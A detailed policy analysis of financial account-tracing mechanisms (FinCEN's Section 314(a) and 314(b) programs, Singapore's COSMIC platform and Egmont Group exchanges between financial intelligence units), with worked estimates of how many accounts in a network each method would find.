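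Ten new accounts per request is a good result for a search that requires little more than a form from the agency. If requests in 2021 named about as many subjects as they do now, that is roughly 1.5 new accounts per subject. But FinCEN's averages, including those in its later fact sheet, cover only the agencies that gave feedback. In 2013 FinCEN had feedback on 47 percent of requests. The Treasury Office of Inspector General found that, by August 2013, FinCEN had feedback on only 165 of the 503 requests (33 percent) it processed between October 2009 and December 2011.

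Investigators whose requests helped to produce an arrest may be more likely to fill in the form than those who found nothing. If only a third of agencies replied, and the rest found no new accounts, the average would fall from 10 to 3.3 per request. The share of requests that contributed to arrests or indictments could be anywhere between 31 and 98 percent. The lower figures are unlikely, since some of the agencies that didn't reply must have found something, but the published averages are probably too high.

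The bias could also sometimes be in the opposite direction. Two agencies told the auditors that investigations can take years, so the outcome may still be unknown when FinCEN asks about it. Long investigations may well involve more accounts than short ones.

The auditors also criticized the question behind the arrest figures. FinCEN asked whether any newly discovered accounts or transactions had helped to obtain a complaint, indictment or arrest, and, if so, "how many?", so some agencies could have counted accounts and others arrests. FinCEN told the auditors that it had clarified its questions in September 2016 and would now wait at least 18 months before asking for feedback. The longer wait may explain part of the rise from 74 to 95 percent, because more cases would have reached an arrest by then.

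Even a perfect survey would not show how many of the arrests would have happened without the search. "Contributed to" could mean that a match provided the key evidence or that it added one more account to a long indictment. The September 2025 version of FinCEN's fact sheet no longer includes feedback figures.

FinCEN gives annual awards to investigators who made good use of Bank Secrecy Act reports. In fiscal 2025, 14 of the 37 nominated cases had used Section 314(a). The nominated cases were all successful prosecutions, so they don't show how often the program fails. They do suggest that it helps in a good share of complex financial cases, and that investigators can win many such cases without it.

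### What silence means

Since banks reply only when they find something, an investigator who hears nothing from a bank cannot tell whether the subject has no account there, the bank searched and missed the account, or the bank never ran the search.

In fiscal years 2010 to 2012, more than 22,000 institutions took part in the program, but only about 2,400 reported a match, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General. The others may have checked the lists and found no one. A bank with 5,000 customers serves roughly one in 50,000 American adults. If the roughly 8,500 subjects from those three years had chosen their banks at random, such a bank would have had about a one in six chance of finding even one of them. But FinCEN could not have distinguished a small bank that searched and found no match from one that never searched, because it would have heard nothing from either.

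How much an investigator can conclude from silence depends on how reliably the bank finds the accounts it holds. If *p* is the chance, before the search, that the subject has an account at the bank, and *c* is the chance that the bank would find and report it, then the chance that an account exists despite the silence is:

**p × (1 − c) / (1 − p × c)**

Suppose there is an even chance that the subject has an account at the bank, and the bank does not report one. If the bank finds 95 percent of such accounts, the chance falls to about 5 percent, and the investigator can reasonably look elsewhere. If the bank finds only half, the chance is still 33 percent. The audit did not measure what share of accounts banks find. The auditors compared 76 of FinCEN's case files with its database and found six duplicate responses, but they did not search banks' records for accounts the banks had failed to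 report.

Bank examiners come closer to testing it. The FFIEC tells them to pick a sample of past requests and check the bank's evidence that it searched the right records and reported its matches on time. FinCEN's website also logs when each bank downloads a list. A bank that never downloaded the list did not search, but a download doesn't prove that anyone ran the names against every system where the bank keeps customer records. Banks don't have to keep records of their searches, although FinCEN recommends it. In 2025, one organization commenting on the program asked FinCEN to clarify how banks should document a decision that there was no match.

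When a bank discovers that it missed a search, it must run it, but only if the request was made in the previous 12 months. It searches the records that existed at the time of the original request and has 14 days to report any match. An investigator may therefore receive a match many months after they stopped expecting one from that bank. If the bank discovers the mistake more than a year after the request, the investigator may never hear of the account.

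Even a diligent bank can miss a match if the request contains too few identifiers. Six of the eight organizations that commented on the program in 2025 asked FinCEN to have agencies supply more of them, mainly to reduce false matches. One suggested requiring the same details that banks collect when they open an account. This would make searches more accurate, but it would exclude subjects for whom investigators have only a name and an old address. Those subjects' accounts are often the hardest to find by other means. Asking agencies to provide all the identifiers they have would avoid that problem.

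Workload may matter as well, particularly at small institutions that check names by hand. FinCEN estimates that answering requests takes each institution about 39 hours a year, assuming 116 requests with five subjects each, or 580 subjects, at an average of four minutes per subject. In fiscal 2025 FinCEN sent out 6,883 subjects, almost twelve times as many, which would take an institution about 459 hours at the same rate. FinCEN notes that most banks use well-established, often automated searches and that most subjects take far less than four minutes, so the true figure may be much lower. Still, a small credit union without good software could face far more work than FinCEN has assumed, and its staff might then check doubtful matches less carefully.

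FinCEN could remove some uncertainty by having each bank confirm, with one click per list, that it had completed the search. This would take each institution 26 clicks a year, or about 361,000 in total at the current number of participants. Investigators could then tell which banks had not searched. They would still not know whether a search had missed an account unless FinCEN or the examiners tested banks with the names of people known to be their customers.

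## Section 314(b): banks sharing suspicions with one another

Section 314(b) lets financial institutions share information directly with each other, whereas in a Section 314(a) search each bank answers the government and never hears what the others found. A bank that sees suspicious money leave for an account at another bank can ask that bank who holds the account and where the money went next. No agency has to request or approve the exchange. Because the banks start from an account rather than a suspect, they can find connected accounts without knowing who is behind them.

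A bank that passes on a customer's details risks a lawsuit for breach of privacy. Section 314(b) offers a safe harbor that protects the bank from liability for sharing the information and for not telling the customer.

### Conditions for protection

Any institution that must run an anti-money laundering program can take part, including banks, casinos, insurers, securities brokers and money services businesses. The eCFR's *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions* requires an institution to first send FinCEN a notice, which is good for one year. Before sharing anything, the institution must also take reasonable steps to check that the other side has filed a notice. FinCEN's *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* (2020) commits the agency to processing registrations within two business days and describes a searchable list of participants that the agency updates in real time.

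An institution may use what it learns only to identify and report money laundering or terrorist activity, to decide whether to open or keep an account or carry out a transaction, or to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act. It must also keep the information secure and confidential. It loses the protection if it fails to give notice, check the other institution or follow the limits on use.

Banks may not show each other their SARs or reveal whether they have filed one, but they can share the facts behind a report, such as the payments and the names on the accounts. Banks that are preparing or have filed a joint SAR may discuss that report among themselves.

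### Following money through three banks

Suppose a scammer persuades a customer of bank A to send $40,000 to an account at bank B. Bank A knows when the money left, what the scammer told the customer and the number of the receiving account. It cannot see who controls that account or what happened to the money.

Bank A finds bank B on FinCEN's list and calls. Bank B has the account holder's name and identity documents, and its records show that most of the money left the same afternoon for an account at bank C. The phone used to log in to the account has also logged in to two others at bank B, under different names. Bank B then gives bank C the phone's device number. Bank C finds the account that received the money and another that the same phone has used. It also sees payments arriving from five more banks, whose customers may be victims too.

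The banks have now connected five accounts, each in a different name. A search for the name on the first account would have found only that one. No single bank could have connected all five, because bank A had the complaint, bank B had a record of the phone, and bank C had the signs of other victims. The example is invented and assumes that every bank keeps device records and is willing to check them.

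The police still know nothing. If the exchange gives a bank reason to suspect money laundering and the bank is subject to SAR rules, it must file a report, usually within 30 days. If the matter is urgent, for instance because the crime is still going on, it must also telephone law enforcement immediately. The banks could trace the money in an afternoon, and investigators might learn of it the same day or weeks later. A joint SAR would put all five accounts in one document, so an investigator who searched for any of the five names would find the others.

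### The June 2026 fact sheet

On 12 June 2026 FinCEN replaced its 2020 fact sheet with a longer list of what banks may share. Banks had hesitated to use Section 314(b) for fraud because the law mentions only terrorist activity and money laundering. The main change is that FinCEN now says suspicion of fraud is enough, and that a bank doesn't have to identify the particular stolen money being laundered.

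FinCEN also confirmed that banks can share information in real time and in any format. Its examples include transaction records, surveillance video, IP addresses, device identification numbers and device locations, according to American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* notes that banks can also share alerts from their monitoring software.

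Much of this was already allowed. In the 2020 version, FinCEN listed fraud among the crimes that can underlie money laundering, and it let banks share IP addresses and video, report attempted transactions and speak to each other by phone. Banks did not have to identify specific proceeds or firmly conclude that the activity was suspicious. A bank with a confident legal department could have done most of what the new fact sheet describes, but many banks evidently wanted explicit written permission to share information about fraud.

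The most useful clarification for finding accounts, though it got less attention, may be that a bank can share information with another bank even if it has no reason to think the other bank has the customer. OCC's *FinCEN Guidance on Voluntary Information Sharing* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, lists this as a highlight. The law firm McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b) information sharing includes fraud* (2026) explains that the regulation lets a bank use shared information to decide whether to open an account, which would make little sense if banks could discuss only existing customers.

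In the example, bank C could therefore ask fifty other registered banks whether they had seen the phone's device number, though none of them would have to check. The request would resemble a Section 314(a) search, but would use an identifier that not every bank in the federal program could look up.

### Linking accounts by device and behavior

A name search misses accounts held in other people's names. A device number can lead to them, because the person who controls the accounts may use the same phone or computer for all of them. This kind of matching might work especially well for an AI agent's accounts, because software has no legal name but still has to connect to a bank from some device.

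Behavior can provide links as well. In its announcement of the fact sheet, the U.S. Treasury gave three examples of fraud indicators that banks can share:

- several accounts with the same or similar identifying information
- logins from places far apart
- a newly added payee followed by a large transfer

Shared identifying details, such as one phone number on four accounts, connect accounts directly. A new payee points to the next account in the chain. Logins from distant places are weaker evidence, because they may mean that a stranger is using the account or only that the customer is traveling. They can still help a bank recognize a mule account, which is in one person's name but moves money for someone else.

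The potential gain is large. In the earlier example of a network with 2,000 accounts, a search by name found 513 and missed 1,260 reachable accounts that were in other names. Suppose half of those 1,260 share a device with an account the banks have already found, and half of that group are at banks that have registered, keep device records and agree to check them. The banks would find another 315 accounts:

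1,260 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 315

(513 + 315) / 2,000 = 0.414, or about 41 percent

That compares with 26 percent for the name search alone. The two halves are guesses, and nobody has published figures to replace them. The calculation also assumes that the banks know which accounts the name search found. They wouldn't, because investigators receive those matches and banks have no right to see them. Someone would have to combine the two sets of results, most likely an investigator who reads the banks' SARs alongside the matches.

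Linking accounts by device also produces mistakes, though different ones from a name search. A family may share a computer, and an office may share an internet connection. A bank that treats such a link as proof could close an innocent person's account, so it makes sense to look for a second connection, such as payments between the accounts.

### Whether the protection would hold up in court

FinCEN reasons that a bank that suspects fraud can share what it knows because the activity may involve money laundering. The law firm Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026) explains that money laundering includes transactions with the proceeds of certain listed crimes, including many kinds of fraud.

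Daniel Stipano, a Davis Polk lawyer who spent decades as an official at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), is not sure a court would agree. He told American Banker that the law protects sharing about money laundering and terrorist financing, not fraud itself, and that "the safe harbor has never been tested judicially." He added that a customer who thinks a bank wrongly disclosed personal information can always sue. A later administration could also rewrite the guidance. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, welcomed the fact sheet but wants Congress to put clear protection into law.

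Himamauli Das, a former acting director of FinCEN, accepts that guidance is not binding in the way a statute is. But he argues that banks have fewer excuses for staying out of 314(b) sharing now that FinCEN has stated its position unambiguously and given legal reasons for it.

FinCEN's argument seems stronger where stolen money has moved. The regulation covers activity that a bank "suspects may involve possible terrorist activity or money laundering," a very low bar that a mule account passing on a victim's savings would easily meet. The argument is weaker for a fraud that failed before it produced any proceeds. A bank that traces a payment from bank A to bank C therefore has a stronger claim to protection than one that circulates the device numbers behind a batch of rejected account applications. Even if a court ruled against FinCEN, a bank would lose only this special protection, and the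 customer would still have to show that the disclosure broke some other law.

Two bank regulators, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, backed FinCEN by drawing attention to the fact sheet on 9 July 2026. The law firm Sidley's *Beyond AML* concludes that regulators now expect banks to use Section 314(b) more widely against fraud. McDermott thinks it is not yet clear whether bank examiners will expect this. The OCC's bulletin fits McDermott's reading better, since the OCC only "continues to encourage" banks to share.

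### How much banks share

In fiscal 2025, FinCEN counted more than 7,200 institutions registered under Section 314(b), about half as many as took part in the Section 314(a) program. More than 1,690 of them, or roughly 23 percent, mentioned Section 314(b) in at least one SAR. About 65,480 SARs mentioned it, or 1.4 percent of the 4.8 million filed, and just over 80 of those 65,480 concerned terrorism.

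These figures probably understate how much banks share. FinCEN encourages banks to mention Section 314(b) in a SAR but does not require it, and banks sometimes conclude after an exchange that they have nothing to report. But a mention in a SAR does not show that the other bank supplied anything useful. The figures also cannot reflect the new fact sheet, because the fiscal year ended in September 2025. If the fact sheet has changed what banks do, the share of SARs that mention Section 314(b) should start to rise in the fiscal 2026 figures, which cover the first three and a half months after the fact sheet came out.

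The program's main weakness is that it's voluntary. A bank doesn't have to register, and it doesn't have to answer another bank's question quickly or at all. The trail ends at the first bank that doesn't answer. If each bank has a 70 percent chance of being registered and giving a useful answer, the chance of following the trail through three banks is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. Large banks hold most accounts and are probably more likely to register, so the chance may be higher for money that stays with them.

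Banks also follow only links that someone has noticed. TD Bank monitored almost none of its domestic ACH payments, so it would have had few suspicions about them to share. An account that has never exchanged money or shared a device with a suspicious one will not come up. A Section 314(a) search could still find it if it is in the suspect's name.

Sharing suspicions can also make it harder to map a whole network. A bank that learns of suspicions about a customer may close the account, as the rule allows. This protects the bank and perhaps the next victim, but it also warns the person who controls the account, who may then move the money to a bank outside the group.

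### Sharing across borders

Section 314(b) generally applies only to institutions in the United States. A foreign bank qualifies if the Bank Secrecy Act requires it to run an anti-money laundering program, and it must register like any other participant. If bank C were a foreign bank without that requirement, the protected exchange would stop at bank B.

Bank B could still choose to tell bank C what it knew. FinCEN's *Cross-Border Information Sharing by Financial Institutions and SAR Confidentiality*, guidance issued in September 2025, clarifies that the Bank Secrecy Act generally does not forbid sharing outside the safe harbor. A US bank can give a foreign bank details of payments, account holders and beneficial owners, along with IP addresses, locations, device numbers and alerts from its monitoring software. It must remove anything that would reveal whether a SAR exists, such as an analyst's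 opinion on whether the activity was suspicious. Sharing payment details is not a forbidden disclosure, even if the recipient guesses from them that the bank filed a SAR.

The bank is allowed to share this information, but Section 314(b) will not protect it if doing so breaks US privacy laws, state laws or the law of the other country, so it has to work out for itself whether any of these stand in the way. According to Clyde & Co, a bank may also pass on information it received from another US bank under Section 314(b) to a foreign affiliate, but only for the permitted purposes, and without the safe harbor unless the affiliate itself qualifies. International banks may therefore find it easier to stop tracing money at the border than to ask their lawyers about every payment.

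### Singapore's COSMIC platform

Singapore has a shared platform for these exchanges called COSMIC (Collaborative Sharing of Money Laundering/Terrorism Financing Information and Cases). The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, launched it on 1 April 2024. According to an official statement carried by Publicnow (2024), it targets criminals who open or control accounts at several banks, knowing that each bank sees only its own part of their activity. The six participating banks are DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citibank, HSBC and Standard Chartered.

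Participating banks can share information about a customer only if the customer's profile or behavior shows certain defined "red flags," according to The Asian Banker (2024). The law provides for three kinds of message: a bank can request information from another participant, provide information without being asked, or put a customer on a watchlist to alert the other participants.

The second and third kinds would require stronger warning signs under MAS's consultation plan, according to *MAS consults on proposed digital platform for FIs to share information* by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. Once a customer's activity crossed the higher threshold, a bank would have to send what it knew to the other participants linked to that activity. Each recipient would then have to reassess its own customer within a reasonable time. This would remove the chief weakness of Section 314(b), which lets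 a bank ignore another bank's warning. But MAS had not yet made sharing mandatory when international assessors reviewed the system in 2025.

Those assessors worked for the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. They reported the results of COSMIC's first year in FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026):

| First year of COSMIC | Result |
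|---|---:|
| Additional suspicious transaction reports | 461 |
| Money involved in those reports | S$1.6 billion (US$1.2 billion) |
| Suspicious customer accounts closed | 1,152 |
| Customers placed under closer monitoring | 91 |

Sun (2026), in *S’pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed*, adds that the banks detected two suspicious networks.

The 461 reports are less than 1 percent of the roughly 56,000 that Singapore's FIU received in an average year from 2020 to 2024. The American share is similar, at 1.4 percent, but it counts any report that mentions an exchange, while the Singaporean figure counts additional reports. The Singaporean reports involved large sums, about S$3.5 million each. None of these figures shows what share of a network's accounts the banks found, and the closure of 1,152 accounts is a poor measure of success for an investigator who would have preferred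 to monitor some of them.

The authorities can learn what banks know sooner through COSMIC than through Section 314(b). Singapore's FIU has direct access to COSMIC information, whereas FinCEN usually has to wait for a SAR. But American banks can share suspicions about a much wider range of crimes. COSMIC initially covered only the misuse of companies and other legal entities, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. FATF considers fraud the most prominent money laundering threat in Singapore, but a scam that used only personal accounts would probably fall outside all three categories.

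FATF recommended adding more institutions and more types of crime. Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026) noted in August that MAS now plans to do both within two years. MAS has to weigh this against the risk that banks might drop customers too readily, which Fintech News Singapore calls "undue de-risking." A mistaken warning could lead several banks to close an innocent person's accounts at once. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023*, participating banks should therefore consider sources besides COSMIC and let customers explain themselves. This is fair to innocent customers, but asking a guilty customer to explain a payment may tip them off.

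American banks could build something similar without a new law. Section 314(b) lets both financial institutions and associations of them share information, and in 2020 FinCEN confirmed that a company that is not a financial institution, such as a compliance vendor, can run one of these associations. Its platform could compare device numbers across all members at once, so the banks would not have to identify each other one by one.

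## The Egmont Group: requests between countries

If a suspect's money goes to a bank in another country, American investigators can't include that bank in a Section 314(a) search, and American banks may stop tracing the money at the border. FinCEN can instead ask that country's FIU for information. FIUs normally make these requests through the Egmont Group, under its *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025), which the heads of the member FIUs last revised in July 2025.

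The Principles bind members, but most describe what an FIU "should" do, and each FIU must still follow its own country's law. The Principles cover money laundering, the crimes that produce the money, and terrorist financing. An FIU could therefore ask about the accounts of an AI agent that stole money. If an agent did serious damage without anyone committing a crime, some FIUs might have no legal basis for answering.

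### From a request to an answer

Suppose an American detective finds a payment from a suspect's company to a bank in Luxembourg. FinCEN writes to Luxembourg's FIU over the Egmont Secure Web, a private network that members have used since 1997. A new version replaced the original in 2023.

FinCEN has to describe the case, explain how it involves Luxembourg and give its reason for asking. It should also say, as far as it can, what the investigators will do with the information. The request should be specific and no broader than necessary, and if it covers an unusually long period, FinCEN has to justify that. The foreign FIU therefore learns much more about the investigation than an American bank does from a Section 314(a) list.

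Luxembourg's FIU should acknowledge the request and then search the suspicious transaction reports it already holds. It should also have access to a wide range of financial, administrative and police records, which in EU countries include a central register of bank accounts. If these are not enough, it should be able to ask banks for more information. Under the Principles, an FIU should be able to run any search for a foreign FIU that it could run for itself, and to share everything it finds, subject to any restrictions either side imposes.

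The answer is therefore limited by the FIU's powers at home. Transparency International's *Financial intelligence units*, based on research in 20 countries, found that gaps in data access, reporting rules, powers and independence hindered FIUs. In a country where the FIU can search only the reports it has received, a request misses any account that no bank has reported, just as a search of American SARs does.

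Foreign FIUs probably run into this problem when they ask the United States for information. FinCEN received 1,131 requests from them in fiscal 2025, but it sent American banks only 1,065 Section 314(a) requests that year, including those for American agencies, so it can't have searched the banks separately for each foreign request. Most foreign FIUs presumably received whatever FinCEN could find in its own database and other records.

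An FIU should not refuse to help merely because the case also involves tax, because banks have a duty of secrecy, or because the other FIU is a police body and it is not. It may refuse if the other FIU cannot protect the information or has repeatedly failed to cooperate in return. It may also refuse because of a domestic investigation into the same people, but only if helping would impede that investigation. The FIU has to justify any refusal.

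Even a complete answer usually gives the detective only a lead, because prosecutors generally have to request foreign bank records again through formal legal channels before they can use them in court. The Egmont Group's *International cooperation is central to effective financial intelligence*, a June 2026 summary of remarks by the group's chair, says the best systems combine fast exchanges between FIUs with formal cooperation for evidence. An investigator following money through several countries may need both kinds of cooperation in each country.

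### Permission to pass the answer on

The FIU that supplies information decides who may see it and for what purpose, and should specify this in its answer. Anyone who wants to use the information in another way needs that FIU's permission. For example, FinCEN cannot forward Luxembourg's answer to another agency unless Luxembourg's FIU allows it.

Under wording that members adopted in May 2022, if FinCEN names the FBI in its request and Luxembourg's FIU answers without objecting, FinCEN may assume it can share the answer with the FBI. Investigators can save time by having FinCEN list every agency on the case in the original request. If they leave out the tax authority and later want to bring tax charges, FinCEN has to go back to Luxembourg's FIU for permission to share the answer with that authority.

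The FIU that supplied the information should refuse permission only in limited circumstances:

- The proposed use falls outside its laws on money laundering and terrorist financing.
- It could damage a criminal investigation.
- It would be clearly disproportionate to the legitimate interests of a person, a company or the country itself.
- It would conflict with fundamental principles of national law.

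FIUs also have to keep foreign information separate enough to enforce these limits. FinCEN can share a foreign FIU's answer with the American agencies that search its database only to the extent that FIU allows. A detective in Ohio may not know that an agency in Texas has already asked Luxembourg about the same suspect, and so may send the same question again.

The rules protect suspects. They also keep FIUs willing to share information, because they are an FIU's only control over what happens abroad to the names and accounts it supplies. The group has enforced them. According to a statement reproduced in the AMLP Forum's *Egmont Group issues statement on FIU Colombia*, the heads of the FIUs suspended Colombia's access to the Secure Web after an unauthorized disclosure of information from another member.

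### Asking every country

FinCEN can ask nearly 14,000 American institutions about the same person on the same day, but the Egmont Group has no equivalent. An FIU may send one request to several others at once if it clearly explains what connects the case to those countries. It should not use a large distribution list unless it can justify the link to every recipient.

Egmont Group members do not routinely ask every other member whether a suspect has accounts in its country. Investigators first need some evidence that points to a country, such as a payment, company registration, passport or IP address. If a suspect has accounts in ten countries but the evidence points to only four, the other six will probably never receive a request.

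The earlier example of a network with 2,000 accounts shows what this does to completeness. The search of American banks found 513 accounts, and 200 were out of its reach. Suppose 150 of those 200 are at banks spread evenly over ten other countries, and investigators have evidence pointing to four of them. That puts 60 accounts within reach of a request. If 30 percent are in the suspect's name, then even a perfect search in all four countries finds only 18 more:

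150 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 18

(513 + 18) / 2,000 = 0.266, or about 27 percent

That is barely better than the 26 percent from American banks alone. Foreign requests would matter much more for a network that kept most of its money abroad, and statements from one foreign account could reveal other names or countries to search. But because of the rule on links, investigators find foreign accounts mostly by following evidence that leads to them.

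There are good reasons for the rule. FIUs sent each other 22,625 requests in 2024. If each had gone to every member, FinCEN would have received about 22,000 requests instead of roughly 1,100. Every member government, including those of Belarus, Venezuela and Saudi Arabia, would also have learned the name of every suspect, and an FIU may have good reason not to tell one of them whom it is investigating.

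The rule would be hardest to defend in an emergency. An AI agent could open accounts in a dozen countries without traveling to any of them, so investigators might have good reason to think it had foreign accounts without knowing where. A request to all 186 members would be hard to justify under the current wording. But the July 2025 Principles tell FIUs to set up an emergency response framework for time-sensitive threats "if needed," and countries could use it to agree in advance on when an FIU may ask every member.

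### Requests and unprompted disclosures

An FIU can also tell another country about a suspicious account without being asked. If Luxembourg's FIU receives a report about an American with several new accounts there, it can send the details to FinCEN. The Egmont Group calls this a spontaneous disclosure. FinCEN does not have to reply, though it should try to give feedback if the information leads to a successful money laundering or terrorist financing case.

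Disclosures can reveal accounts that American investigators had no reason to look for, in countries they would not have thought to ask. But they depend on a bank noticing something suspicious and on the foreign FIU realizing that another country would want to know, so an investigator with a deadline cannot rely on one arriving in time.

| Exchanges | Requests | Unprompted disclosures |
|---|---:|---:|
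| Sent by Egmont members, 2024 | 22,625 | 106,736 |
| Sent by FinCEN, fiscal 2025 | 539 | 359 |
| Received by FinCEN, fiscal 2025 | 1,131 | 888 |

Worldwide, FIUs reported almost five times as many voluntary disclosures as requests, but the two totals aren't directly comparable. The disclosures include those sent to police and other authorities abroad, while the requests are only those between member FIUs. Both totals also depend on how many FIUs supplied data to the Egmont Group that year. FinCEN, by contrast, sends more requests than disclosures.

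Member FIUs received 22.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2024, about a thousand for every request they sent each other. Some requests cover one or two people or companies and others cover more than 50, so there are more suspects than requests.

FinCEN sent about half as many requests abroad in fiscal 2025 as it sent to American banks under Section 314(a). Only 5 of the 37 cases nominated for its annual awards used the Egmont exchange, while 14 used Section 314(a). Many of the cases may have had no foreign accounts worth pursuing. Investigators may also avoid the exchange because they expect it to be slow, or they may go to foreign police directly.

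FinCEN received 1,131 requests and sent 1,115 responses in the same year, so it seems to be keeping up. These figures do not show how quickly it answered, and some responses may have been to requests from the year before. A response can also be a statement that FinCEN found nothing.

### Members and their powers

The Egmont Group had 186 members by July 2026, up from 182 a year earlier. Its *2026 Egmont Plenary, Baku, Azerbaijan Co-Chairs’ Statement* (2026) lists the newest as the FIUs of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eswatini, Madagascar and Rwanda. Those of Equatorial Guinea, The Gambia, Mozambique, Nauru and Sierra Leone joined the previous year.

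Mainland China, Iran and North Korea are not members, although Taiwan is. An FIU can still send a request to a non-member if both sides' laws allow it, but it can't use the Secure Web or rely on the group's rules. Mainland China's absence probably matters most for finding accounts, because its banking system is so large.

Some FIUs need a signed agreement with each partner before they can exchange information, even if both are Egmont members. Members signed 47 such agreements at the July 2025 plenary and another 33 in 2026. If a case leads to a country without the necessary agreement, the investigator may have to wait for lawyers to negotiate one.

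An FIU that gets no cooperation from another member can complain to the group, but this is unlikely to help with the case that prompted the complaint. In 2024–25 the group finished reviewing two formal complaints and found that the FIUs involved, which its annual report did not name, had broken some of its requirements. The next step was to draw up action plans for the two FIUs to correct the problems.

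If the foreign FIU finds an account, the investigators may want it to hold the money there. About 70 percent of the FIUs in the group's survey can suspend a transaction, but only about 42 percent can freeze funds. The Egmont Group encourages FIUs to check what a partner can do before asking for this help, since these powers can be narrow. Only 83 of the 139 said that their power to suspend transactions covers every type of financial institution, and 19 said that theirs covers institutions that have already filed a suspicious report. An FIU whose power is limited to those institutions could not use it to hold money in an account whose bank had never filed one.

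The group's work on recovering criminal assets recommends giving FIUs wider powers to freeze money. This would help most when FIUs discover several accounts at once in different countries, since a quick freeze in one country can alert the owner, who could then empty an account in another country where a freeze needs a court order.

### How long an answer takes

The Egmont Group encourages FIUs to send at least an interim, partial or negative reply within 30 business days, or about six weeks, but it sets no deadline for a complete answer. An FIU could meet the 30-day target by replying that it had found one account and was waiting to hear from two banks.

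| Search | Time allowed for a reply |
|---|---|
| Section 314(a) request to US banks | 14 days from posting |
| Ordinary request to a foreign FIU | At least an interim, partial or negative reply encouraged within 30 business days |
| Urgent request to a foreign FIU | Best efforts to meet the time requested |
| Exceptional and urgent request between EU FIUs | One working day under the 2024 directive |

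The six weeks also start only when the foreign FIU receives the request. Before that, FinCEN must hear from the investigators, check that it has enough information and write to its counterpart. Afterward, it must pass the answer on. If money has moved through three countries and investigators need each answer to know which country to ask next, three replies at the six-week target take 18 weeks. A suspect could have closed all the accounts by then.

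Answers to urgent requests can come much faster. The requesting FIU has to mark the request as urgent and explain why, and the receiving FIU should do its best to answer within the time requested. If they disagree about the urgency, they should discuss it and find a solution. FIUs should not use this route when police have already requested the same information through another channel. FIUs also have a separate arrangement for recalling stolen payments, where the first hours matter most.

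There is less evidence on response times. The group publishes annual statistics on how many requests its members send, but not on how many days the answers take. The best recent comparison is the Egmont Group's *Enhancing the effectiveness of the AML/CFT mechanism through a horizontal analysis* (2025), which covers 23 jurisdictions, mostly in Europe, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. Its regional group of FIUs read the evaluations of each jurisdiction by FATF and its European counterpart, MONEYVAL, and counted the recurring strengths and weaknesses.

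Jurisdictions with moderate or low ratings often answered foreign requests slowly and sent few unprompted disclosures. Some had no good way of deciding which requests to handle first. The FIUs in better-rated jurisdictions tended to have stronger computer systems, enough staff and wider access to data. The authors concluded that many of the problems, including delays in international cooperation, were systemic rather than confined to particular countries.

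This is fairly persuasive because it comes from FIUs describing their own region's failings. But it doesn't show how long an investigator should expect to wait, because an evaluator might describe both a two-month and a ten-month wait as a delay. The analysis also uses the previous round of evaluations, and a country that got a poor rating then may have bought new software or hired more analysts since.

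Planners can reasonably assume that a well-run FIU will take six weeks to answer an ordinary request and that others will take longer. This estimate would be less of a guess if FIUs published how long they take to send first and final replies. The Secure Web already carries the messages, so measuring the time between them should not be difficult.

### Faster exchanges in the European Union

FIUs in the European Union have their own secure network, FIU.net. The Egmont Group accepts it as an alternative to the Secure Web because it meets at least the same standards of security and reliability.

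A 2024 EU directive also sets a much shorter deadline for emergencies. It requires FIUs to answer each other within one working day in exceptional and urgent cases, and it is not limited to terrorism. A 2019 directive had already required countries to let their FIUs exchange information in such cases when they related to terrorism, or to organized crime associated with it. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) found that all 26 countries bound by the 2019 directive (every member except Denmark) had correctly written this requirement into national law.

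The one-day rule for replies is not yet guaranteed everywhere. It comes from an EU directive, so an FIU has to follow it only once its country has made it national law, and member countries have until 10 July 2027 to do that. The rule also covers only exceptional cases. If FIUs start calling every fraud exceptional, replies may be no faster overall, because analysts will have to put other requests aside.

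In July 2026 the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) proposed rules that would remove the need for some requests. The draft sets out when a report of suspicious activity received in one EU country concerns another and should go to that country's FIU, according to International Adviser's *AMLA consults on new rules for cross-border information exchanges*. The FIU that received the report would send either the full report or a shorter message with the key data.

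AMLA designed the criteria so that software in FIU.net could apply them automatically to standardized fields in the reports. For example, a Spanish bank might report a customer whose money came from an account in Poland. If the bank entered the Polish connection in the right field, Poland's FIU could receive the information without a Spanish analyst noticing the connection or a Polish analyst asking for it.

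AMLA says that FIUs' practices currently differ between countries, "creating delays and legal uncertainty." Automatic sharing should help reports reach the right country faster, but it can't make banks file them sooner, and it won't work well if banks leave the relevant fields blank. It could also send FIUs so many reports that they stop reading them, which is why AMLA says it wants to avoid sharing too much as well as too little.

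The consultation ran until 6 October 2026. The rules would apply only among EU countries, so FinCEN would still depend on requests and on disclosures that a foreign analyst decides to send.

### Matching names without sharing the list

The Egmont Group is developing a tool that could partly solve the problem of finding the right country. In its *Request for Proposals*, it asked companies to build a system that would let one FIU check which of its suspects also appear on another FIU's list, without showing the other FIU all the names it searched for.

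Suppose FinCEN has 500 suspects whose foreign accounts it wants to find. It could compare its list with the records of an FIU in another country, find that three of the suspects appear there, and send an ordinary request about those three. The match would meet the Egmont Group's requirement for a link to that country, and the foreign FIU would not learn about the other 497. If enough members joined, FinCEN could check dozens of countries in the time it now takes to write to one.

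The system was still in development when the Egmont Group published its 2024–2025 annual report. On 23 October 2026, the group's *News and Events* page carried an item about its chair's participation in a summit of the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime (GCFFC), a public-private group based in Vienna, though the headline, "Reaching New Speed in FIU-to-FIU Information Sharing," sounded like news of a breakthrough. None of the Egmont Group's headlines from then until 1 December announced the launch of a matching system.

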